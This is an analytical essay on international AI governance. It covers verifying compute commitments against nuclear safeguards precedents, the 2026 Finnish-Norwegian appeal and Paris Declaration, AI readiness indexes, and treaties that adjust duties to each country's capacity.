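If a state gains 10 from breaking a commitment and loses 40 when caught, checks only have to catch more than one violation in four to deter it. But they have to work quickly, because a report that arrives six months after a three-month training run is too late to stop it. States that keep their commitments also need verification, since a rival that wrongly suspects them of cheating may start to cheat itself.

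### Declaring, measuring and inspecting

When a state declares a data centre with, say, 100,000 AI chips, other states can check the declaration against an independent measurement, such as the site's electricity use. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site should draw about 140 megawatts. Grid records showing 200 megawatts could mean that the site has about 43,000 undeclared chips, or only that its cooling system is inefficient. To find out which, inspectors have to enter the building, count the chips, read the logs and talk to the staff.

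Declaring requires the least work from an international body because national officials do most of it. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an arrangement in which governments collect and analyse their own data, and the UN compiles the reports and asks follow-up questions. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way. But a ministry that cannot judge whether companies' figures are plausible would simply pass them on.

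The EU has a similar problem with companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties for frontier developers depend on the developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing use and test results for itself.

### What outsiders can check

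| What an agreement might cover | What outsiders can check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales and customs records, serial numbers | Someone must compare the records with the actual chips |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | None of these shows what the chips compute |
| Large training runs | Chip logs, power use over several weeks | Logs contain trade secrets |
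| Published safety procedures | The text, and internal records of its use | A company can publish a procedure and not follow it |
| Test results | A repeat of the test on the same version | The developer must grant access to the model |
| Algorithms | Publications, interviews with staff | An idea leaves no physical trace |
| Small training runs | Very little from outside | They resemble ordinary computing |
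| Copied weights | Very little | The original file does not change |

Size makes the difference between the large runs and the small ones. The number of operations in a training run, C, is:

C = N × r × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, r the operations each can perform per second, u the share of that speed they reach in practice, and t the time in seconds. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and reach 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days and uses as much power as a small city. A run of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 of the same chips also takes about 29 days but draws only about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a factory might use, and nobody could distinguish it from weather forecasting from outside.

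Test results are easier to check when the tester and the developer agree on which model they are discussing. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector with access to the weights can then confirm that the developer is running the model that passed the test.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods overlap deliberately. If each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least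 one would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). But the study found that many of the devices had yet to be built or stress-tested, so any such probability is a guess.

Location checks are closer to use. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. In May 2025 US legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips. In December Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. The method shows which country a chip is in but not what it is used for.

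A more ambitious design would also check how chips are used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor next to the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could confirm that the chip had obeyed an agreed rule without revealing the owner's data. States would have to trust the processor's design, and the millions of chips already in use lack such a processor.

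The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

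| Proposal | Technical readiness | What the host state must supply |
|---|---|---|
| National reports to an international body | Usable now | A reporting law and officials who can question the figures |
| Whistleblower channels and staff interviews | Usable now | Legal protection and an office that can keep secrets |
| Chip location checks | Software exists for recent chips | Import and ownership records, and a duty on owners to respond |
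| Monitoring devices in data centres | Needs development and adversarial testing | Entry for inspectors and engineers to work with them |
| A guarantee processor beside each chip | Research stage | New chips and experts who can examine the design |
| A cap on training with monitored clusters | Chips can be counted, but checks on their use are immature | Nearly everything above, and the power to close a cluster |

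The methods that are ready thus depend mostly on law and administration, where many governments are comparatively strong. Qiao and colleagues found that verification and compliance were among the weaker areas in the countries they assessed. They recommend coordinating this work so that others can check commitments, compare them, and follow them over time.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The standard safeguards agreement requires each state to run its own system to account for and control this material. The agency audits the state's records and takes its own measurements.

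The accounts begin at the plant. Its operator measures the material that arrives and leaves and informs the national authority, which must report each change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. From time to time the operator also measures everything on the site. The difference between the books and the stock is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

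If a plant starts with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 50, it should have 130. If the operator then finds 129.2, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kilograms. Scales and laboratory analyses are never exact, so this gap does not prove theft. With a standard error of 0.5 kilograms, measurement error alone could plausibly explain it.

Inspectors compare a nuclear plant's records with the state's reports, weigh items again and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories. They also use seals and cameras, partly because accounting becomes less informative as a plant handles more material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount.

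For all this to work, the state needs a law that makes operators open their records, an authority with trained accountants, and plants with calibrated instruments. It also has to let foreign inspectors in. Roughly a hundred states have so little nuclear material that a simplified protocol applies to them. Since 2005, its revised text has required even these states to submit an initial report and accept inspections, so they still need an official who can credibly report how little they have.

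Auditing declared material can miss what a state hides. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and more than 140 states now apply it. If the IAEA finds a breach, its governing board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, so the consequences depend on other governments.

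### Where the comparison with computing fails

Nuclear accounting works because material removed from a plant is no longer in its inventory, and a careful count can show that it is missing. The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is called material unaccounted for (MUF). There is no equivalent measure for a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

Chips are physical objects, and only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start counting them there. But a count shows only how much computing a country could do. A chip used to train a dangerous model looks the same afterwards as one used to forecast the weather, so inspectors would also need a continuous record of how the chips were used.

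The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little because it depends on physics, but better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given AI ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold to control the same ability, and each reduction would extend the rules to more sites and countries.

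The most serious difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but exempts the five it recognises as having them, which accept inspections only at places they choose to offer. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, where most of the computing power is. An agreement would instead have to open the strongest states to inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missiles, and the IAEA's experience with smaller states is little guide to persuading them.

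### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling foreign colleagues about AI in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned about the speed of development. He argued that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (NTB, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). On 21 September, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal.

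*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long. It calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

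These powers are modest. An institution that "enables" verification might send its own inspectors or only publish a manual for national ones. The text sets no threshold and does not specify who would measure whether a model had crossed it. A right to convene states would still be useful, because governments now have no agreed procedure for an emergency meeting about a model.

The number of signatories depends on the date and the method of counting. The Finnish press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, but one of the 22 is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The first 20 countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total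 a day later at 21 countries and the Commission, and *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026) put it at about 30 by 2 November. The United States, China, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were not on the launch list.

The appeal quickly drew criticism in Norway, where the professor Morten Goodwin told Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, that it has no real power. That is accurate, but the same is true of most treaties when governments first propose them. The plan to build on existing mechanisms may be the weaker part of the appeal. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had already called the UN's new AI bodies "mostly powerless", and neither the scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue can carry out inspections.

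The day after the launch, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026). He has also called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, still promised to keep seeking an agreement on AI security, as Uuk reports. After the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Congress needs two-thirds majorities to pass domestic safety rules over a president's veto, and it cannot negotiate a treaty in his place.

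On 9 November some of the same governments met in Paris with developers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign. The companies committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. The declaration also provides for publishing the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format, which would help countries that can interpret test results but can't run the tests themselves. It calls verification urgent, but it goes less far than the September appeal on a new institution, promising only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

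Canada is pursuing a related plan, a "technology stability" board that Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed to other leaders. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed such an organisation with his counterparts in September. On 3 December he was still arguing that a global safety board needed to be set up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026). In early December 2026, the board remained a proposal without a founding text.

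Norway has meanwhile turned to smaller groups. It will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It also signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), under which the British AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, intend to share their practice in testing and evaluation. The statement creates no legal obligations. Norway is one of the richest countries in the world and a leader of the campaign for verification, yet it expects to learn part of the necessary skill from the United Kingdom.

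### Who has to be able to verify

Most large clusters are in two countries, so a verification system for frontier training might need inspectors at only a few dozen sites. That favours using a small group of specialists, as with tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Countries without large data centres could rely on an international body's findings, much as most states rely on the IAEA.

Uncertain findings are difficult to act on, and most early findings would be uncertain. Suppose that inspectors monitor 200 data centres, of which two are breaking the rules. Their instruments detect 90% of breaches but also wrongly flag 5% of the sites that comply. On average they will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms will be real. Someone has to decide which alarms justify a visit, and later whether the evidence justifies an accusation. A government with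 no one who understands these numbers may overreact to the first alarms and then start ignoring them.

Existing treaties offer some support for wider participation. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests shares its sensor data with all member states, and the treaty leaves the final judgement about a suspicious event to them. The treaty is not in force, but the sensors and the data service operate. Brazil and Argentina went further in 1991, when they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. The two had been nuclear rivals, and taking part in inspections gave each a reason to believe the results.

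A state with technical skill may still reject what inspectors find. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had some of the best intelligence services in the world, invaded anyway and found no such programme. For governments without spy satellites, the agency's report had been the main independent evidence against a powerful state's claims. This is a strong argument for having an international inspectorate and for giving weaker states enough expertise to defend its findings in public.

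The number of countries that need their own verifiers also depends on the limit they agree on. A rule for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would affect a handful of companies. The proposal by Scher and colleagues covers clusters from about 16 H100 chips, which cost less than half a million dollars at $30,000 each, so universities in many middle-income countries could own one. Under that proposal, almost every state would need a register and someone to check it. Even under the 10²⁶ rule, chips would pass through the ports of countries that train no frontier models, and customs officers there would have to recognise and record them.

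There is a convincing case for concentrating the instruments and most of the inspectors, but not for concentrating the judgement of what their findings mean. Norway can ask the United Kingdom to interpret a finding, but Kenya and South Africa, which also signed the appeal, might hear opposite explanations of an alarm from Washington and Beijing. A team of perhaps five analysts, shared among several African governments, could examine the evidence and ask for a second visit. The team would cost little compared with the inspections, but it could do this work only if the agreement entitled members to the underlying data and not just a summary.

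## Measuring capacity, and telling inability from unwillingness

If a state fails to carry out a common rule because it cannot pay engineers, other countries can contribute to the salaries. But the money may be spent on conferences instead if the government does not want the rule enforced. Treaty partners and donors therefore need to find out both what a state can do and why it has not done more. Several organisations score countries on their readiness for AI, but most of the scores provide little information about enforcement.

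### Checking the 40-point gap

Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index 2025, which covers 40 countries, as evidence that middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 percentage points in putting regulation into practice. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) gave the same figure six months earlier and attributed it to the index's "institutional dimension".

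The index's own report gives different numbers. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, group 43 indicators into 17 dimensions and four pillars, with these average scores out of 100:

| Pillar | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −1 |
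| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | 20 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −3 |

The widest gap is 24 points, and it concerns research, computing and industry, not regulation. None of the 17 dimensions is called institutional, though one of them could still have a gap of more than 40 points. The most likely is "overall governance readiness", which Zeng and colleagues describe as covering implementation capabilities. But they calculate it from general measures that are not specific to AI rules, such as the World Bank's governance indicators and the Human Development Index. The 20-point gap in governance instruments is safer to quote.

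Even the 20-point gap mostly reflects documents. A country gets 100 points for having a national AI strategy and none for lacking one. The score for governance bodies depends on whether a country has set up or designated one, however few people work there. Zeng and colleagues also counted Norway and the EU members in their sample as enforcing the AI Act, although their data end in March 2025, when little more than the Act's bans applied and states still had months left to name their authorities.

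The effectiveness pillar covers public attitudes, internet access, open models, the share of women among researchers and the number of papers on AI governance, but not inspections or fines. If a country lacks data for an indicator and has no earlier value, Zeng and colleagues fill the gap using the country's other scores. This common method assumes that a country does about as well on the missing indicators as on the measured ones.

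### The other instruments

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* produces a separate diagnosis for each country instead of a ranking. UNESCO and the country share the work of examining whether existing laws, policies and institutions can cope with AI. Unlike a score, a country report can show why an agency doesn't function, but such reports are hard to compare. A government that helps write its report also has an interest in the conclusions.

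The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, has the widest coverage. Its latest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), assesses 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars. It now measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, whereas earlier editions covered only AI in public services. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the year of this change, so part of the rise may come from the new method. The 2026 edition corrects one from December 2025, which ranked China sixth, according to *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025).

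The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and is a simple average of four parts. The Bank for International Settlements lists these as digital infrastructure; people's skills and the labour market; innovation and ties to the wider economy; and regulation and ethics. The values still date from 2023. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) reports average scores of 0.68 out of 1 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (Portulans Institute, 2025) classes both the Oxford and IMF indexes as measures of AI development and adoption, and puts governance in a separate category.

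A country's rank often depends on the choice of index. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven indexes and found an average correlation of only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, although this is partly because some indexes cover 36 countries and others more than 170. The Oxford and IMF indexes had a correlation of 0.93, so they probably measure much the same thing, perhaps general administrative quality. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index" by publishing strategies or opening showcase institutions.

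### How an average hides a missing part

Suppose a regulator scores 80 out of 100 for staff, 80 for budget and 80 for equipment, but only 10 for access to models, because the law does not let it demand any. One can combine the scores in several ways:

- Arithmetic mean: (80 + 80 + 80 + 10) / 4 = 62.5
- Geometric mean: (80 × 80 × 80 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 48
- Minimum: 10

A regulator that has to examine how a foreign chatbot works internally needs all four parts of capacity, so the minimum is the best measure of its position. Without access, good engineers have nothing to examine. The geometric mean suits tasks in which one part can partly make up for a shortage in another, as when skilled staff manage with old equipment. The arithmetic mean treats ten points of budget as a full replacement for ten points of access, which may be acceptable in a broad comparison of development but is wrong for examining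 a chatbot.

| Scores for staff, budget, equipment and access | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 10 | 62.5 | 48 | 10 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100, 80, 80, 10 | 67.5 | 50 | 10 |
| 80, 80, 80, 30 | 67.5 | 63 | 30 |

On the arithmetic mean, a country that scores 60 on everything can rank below one that scores higher elsewhere but has almost no access, though the first country is probably better able to do the job. The mean is also a poor guide to what governments should improve. Twenty more points for staff raise it as much as twenty more for access, so a minister who wants a better rank can choose whichever is easier.

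If a country is rated by the lowest of its four scores, one faulty score can make its capacity look too low. This method also assumes that 60 for staff and 60 for access are equally adequate, which nobody has established. It would be better to publish the four scores separately and state how much of each part the task requires.

Published totals hide similar differences. In the December version of the Oxford index, the Philippines scored 84.5 for policy capacity but 48.11 for AI infrastructure and 42.46 for development and diffusion, according to Context.ph (2026). The Philippines' total was 57.76, Cruz reports. Egypt had nearly the same total, 57.5, but scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity. Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom also scored 100, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Egypt and Serbia match the United Kingdom on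 policy capacity even though the United Kingdom has a large AI Security Institute, so that score can't be measuring the capacity to test models.

### Documents and work done

Capacity can be measured from documents, by checking whether a country has a strategy, a law or a named authority. It could also be measured by work done, such as how many complaints an authority answered, how many models it tested and how many of its orders companies obeyed. The Atlantic Council argues for mapping who can perform each function and repeating the exercise as the technology changes.

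Among the large indexes, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to measuring capacity. Researchers in 135 countries looked for public evidence that governments had acted on their AI frameworks between November 2023 and September 2025. Where a framework covered a topic, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the global South.

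The standard for implementation was low, since a training course could count. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had run courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring and evaluation. The index's methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), acknowledges that the scores do not show whether measures achieve their aims, and that differences in what countries publish may affect how much evidence researchers can find. A regulator that makes a company correct its chatbot without publicising the case could therefore receive less credit than a ministry that publicises a workshop.

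Wealthier countries also find guidance easier than enforcement. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that most countries have bodies to oversee or advise on AI in government, but that these mainly issue guidance. Most also commit to transparency about algorithms, yet few keep an open register of the algorithms they use.

### Why rules stay on paper

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep the treaties they join, and that when they fail, the usual causes are vague wording, limited means and the time that social and economic change takes. They therefore thought other states should respond with clearer rules and practical help, and only rarely with punishment.

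George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply, but argued that many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. Let r be the number of model tests that a treaty requires each year, b the number a state would have run without the treaty, and a the number it actually runs. Then:

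Compliance rate = a / r

Effect of the treaty = a − b

If a state would run 10 tests without a treaty and the treaty requires 10, compliance is 100% but the treaty has no effect. If the treaty requires 40 and the state runs 28, compliance is only 70%, but the treaty has added 18 tests. Easy treaties can thus have high compliance rates while changing little. The more a treaty requires, the more a state can gain by evading it, so Downs and his co-authors expected demanding treaties to need stronger enforcement.

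*Building State Capability* (Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, 2017) describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which governments copy the form of successful institutions without their function. A new agency can win approval and money from abroad whether or not it works, so its government has little reason to do the harder job of making it work.

For AI rules, these explanations lead to different expectations:

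| What one can observe | Lack of capacity or clarity | Lack of incentive | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that fall short | Poor states, or all states if the rule is vague | States whose own companies or ministries would bear the cost | States that depend on foreign approval or funding |
| Tasks they neglect | Expensive or technically difficult ones | Politically costly ones, even if they are cheap | Work that outsiders do not see |
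| Effect of new money | More tests and investigations | Little change | More documents, offices and events |
| Effect of a credible penalty | Little change until the means exist | Better compliance | Better appearances |

Differences between tasks give some support to the incentive explanation. Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries have a framework requiring the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, the lowest share of any topic. A list of systems costs much less than a testing laboratory, but it exposes ministries to criticism. By comparison, 53% of countries have a framework for AI literacy, which hardly anyone opposes. Capacity may still play a part, because a government that buys software through dozens of offices may not know what it has.

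### An able state, a late state and a poor one

The United States is the clearest case of ability without willingness. It ranks first in the Oxford index and, according to NDTV's *International Monetary Fund Maps 174 Countries Artificial Intelligence Readiness*, scores 0.77 on the IMF's, yet its president rejects an international body to control AI. A lack of incentive explains this well, since American companies would bear much of the cost. The United States fell from first to second, behind China, in the AGILE Index, which institutes in Beijing produce. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to more lenient policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on AI safety. The score therefore fell because of a political decision, while the country's technical capacity stayed the same.

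Compliance statistics also leave out states that refuse to join, so a treaty can have a very high compliance rate because the states that would find it most burdensome never ratified it. Unwillingness may also turn into inability over time. Congress and the administration have chosen to give the US testing centre a small budget, and an outsider who sees only the number of staff could mistake that choice for a lack of means.

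Denmark scores 0.78 on the IMF index, slightly more than the United States, yet it had no supervisors in place for the AI Act's transparency rules when they began to apply. Estonia, fifth on the IMF index by Levy Yeyati's account, had named no authority under the Act by June 2026. Poverty explains neither case. Chayes and Chayes would point to the time that legislation takes, while Downs and his co-authors would point out that the delay had almost no consequences for these governments. Both accounts are plausible for Denmark. Deliberate evasion seems unlikely there, because Danish industry wanted a regulator it could consult. Imitation is also a poor explanation, since Denmark has effective regulators in related fields.

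Rwanda had raised less than 2% of the estimated cost of its AI policy as of 2023, so a lack of means is the natural explanation for its unopened AI office. Chowdhury and Das call such gaps structural and say they are not a matter of political will. But a difference in average scores between rich and poor countries cannot prove this, because income affects both a government's means and its dependence on foreign suppliers and donors. A government that was only imitating others might also write a policy with foreign help and never open the office. As evidence against imitation, Chowdhury and Das cite research that found Rwanda's protection of its data to be genuine, not just for show.

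Even basic facts about Rwanda's capacity are uncertain. Chowdhury and Das put the share of the population online at 62% in 2024. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, give 32%, using figures from the UN's telecommunications agency.

In other countries, it is harder to tell inability from unwillingness. Cai and Guan list a planned AI development centre in Ghana at $250 million, but the country's promised Responsible AI Office did not exist in April 2026. One per cent of that sum would pay ten officials $25,000 a year for ten years. If Ghana finances the centre itself, a lack of money can't fully explain why the office was missing. Bangladesh's plan for seven regulatory bodies, with few specialists to staff even one, looks more like imitation. Policy documents can also serve the interests of those who help write them. Chowdhury and Das report that a Google paper recommending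 cloud services guided Nigeria's 2025 strategy, and that Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy.

None of the three explanations fully covers a lack of bargaining power. In a foreword to the report by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, rejects the view that poorer countries mainly lack capacity. He points out that Peru has written a comprehensive binding law, but that such countries have to regulate technologies they depend on and cannot replace. In another foreword, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme puts more weight on money, infrastructure and technical skill, though he also mentions bargaining power.

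The figures give Dhar's view some support. When a framework in the global South covers a topic, the coverage is non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the global North. Writing a binding law costs little more than writing a strategy, so money alone doesn't explain the difference well. A government that fears losing its main cloud supplier can pass a strict law but has good reasons not to, and more training for its officials would not remove them.

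### Capability as the main explanation

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University, treat capability as the "primary explanatory variable" for how countries in the global South govern AI. They reason that a state's means determine which choices it has, and that ideology and strategy matter only within those limits. They assess five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions and regulation. They combine these assessments with each government's priorities to define four types of country. Rwanda and Kenya put development first, Malaysia and Vietnam use regional cooperation to balance outside rules, India and Brazil try to shape rules of their own, and Fiji and Costa Rica mostly adopt rules from elsewhere.

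The study's strength is its use of evidence beyond policy texts. Cai and Guan require at least two or three kinds of hard data for each classification, and they warn that a state can publish a strategy without being able to govern AI. But they include only the global South, so they don't test their explanation against a state like the United States, which is able to support common rules but refuses. Their measure of capability also includes national strategies and data-protection laws, which are partly the choices that capability is supposed to explain.

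Some of Cai and Guan's own cases fit their argument poorly. Rwanda, Mexico, Ghana and Costa Rica rank between 74th and 79th in the Oxford index, yet they fall into three different types. Uruguay ranks 55th and has 92% of its people online, but it is in the group with the weakest capability, while South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th) are in the group with the strongest. A single rank isn't enough to refute a classification based on several indicators, but these cases suggest that priorities matter a good deal among countries with similar means. Capability convincingly explains why Fiji cannot run a frontier testing laboratory, but it explains less well why one government enforces a modest rule and another with the same resources does not.

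### Data that would separate the explanations

Budgets would be a good place to start. If a government pays for data centres and AI promotion from its own revenue but relies on donors for oversight, a general lack of money does not fully explain that reliance. The comparison would have to use actual spending, because announced sums often include private investment or money that never arrives.

Researchers could also study what happens when funding arrives. Suppose regulators in one group of countries receive money for testers and go from 2 tests a year to 9, while regulators in a similar group without the money go from 2 to 4. The estimated effect is (9 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 5 extra tests a year, which would support the capacity explanation. If the funded group produced only more strategies and workshops, imitation would be more likely. But donors tend to choose keen governments, so the comparison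 would mix the effect of money with that of willingness unless donors allocated the first grants by lottery or phased them in by a rule unrelated to enthusiasm.

To test whether vague rules weaken enforcement, one could compare enforcement before and after clear guidance is published, in countries whose budgets did not change. Testing the argument of Downs and his co-authors requires a record of what each state was doing before it joined a treaty. Few governments publish such a record, and nobody can reliably reconstruct one years later.

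Testing directly whether an institution works can be quite cheap. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Alberto Chong and colleagues posted ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries and checked whether they came back, as an international postal convention requires. About 60% did. Researchers could likewise send AI regulators the same documented complaint about a chatbot, varying whether it concerns a foreign company, a domestic one or a ministry, and record who replies, how soon and with what result. A regulator that lacks capacity would probably handle all the complaints badly, whereas one that pursues the foreign company but ignores the ministry has shown that it is able to handle such complaints.

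## Treaties that adjust duties to what each country can do

If a state wants to carry out a common rule but lacks the means, its treaty partners can give it more time, a smaller duty or money. A treaty duty that varies in these ways with a country's means is called a differentiated obligation. The Council of Europe's AI convention has none, but trade and ozone treaties have used them for years. Aviation and health rules set much the same duties for every country, and their records show the results of that approach.

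### Trade: each country sorts its own duties

The Trade Facilitation Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) requires members to simplify their customs procedures. It took effect on 22 February 2017, after two-thirds of the WTO's 164 members had accepted it, according to the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*. Developing countries sort its provisions into three categories. They apply category A at once, or within a year if they are among the least-developed countries, the UN's group of the poorest. They apply the other two later, category B on a date they choose and category C only after receiving help to build the necessary capacity.

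No one has to approve this sorting, but the treaty text in the TFA Database's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement* does set deadlines, though generous ones, for choosing dates. A least-developed country had up to five and a half years, until August 2022, to give its final dates for category C. If a country names no date and asks for no extension, it must comply within a year of the deadline. A country that warns the others in time that it may miss its date gets one automatic extension, of up to 18 months for a developing country and three years for a least-developed one. If it still can't comply with a category C provision and gets no further extension, five independent experts examine its case.

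The delays can add up. Suppose a least-developed country chose to start applying one provision in August 2025 and then used its full automatic extension. Such countries are also protected from trade disputes over a provision for eight years after they start to apply it, so no other member could bring a case until August 2036, more than 19 years after the agreement took effect.

Donors promise only to "facilitate" assistance on mutually agreed terms, so none of them owes a particular sum. But a country that still lacks capacity does not have to comply until it acquires it, which gives exporters' governments a reason to pay for the help. The results are hard to judge because the WTO tracks progress mainly through the dates that members notify, and the passing of a date does not mean that lorries cross the border faster.

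### Ozone: a fixed delay and a fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *Article 5*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, let a developing country delay the main controls by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person a year and stayed below that level during the delay. A country of 50 million people could therefore use almost 15,000 tonnes a year, but it could not build a large new CFC industry while others were closing theirs.

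After the delay, developing countries must reduce consumption in steps with fixed dates. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products, they had to freeze consumption in 2013 at its average level for 2009 and 2010, then cut it to 90% of that level by 2015, 65% by 2020 and 32.5% by 2025. Consumption must reach zero by 2030, apart from a small allowance for uses such as servicing old equipment.

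Richer parties pay for much of this through the Multilateral Fund, which under UNEP's *Article 10* meets "all agreed incremental costs". An incremental cost is the extra amount a country spends because of the treaty:

Incremental cost = cost with the treaty − cost without it

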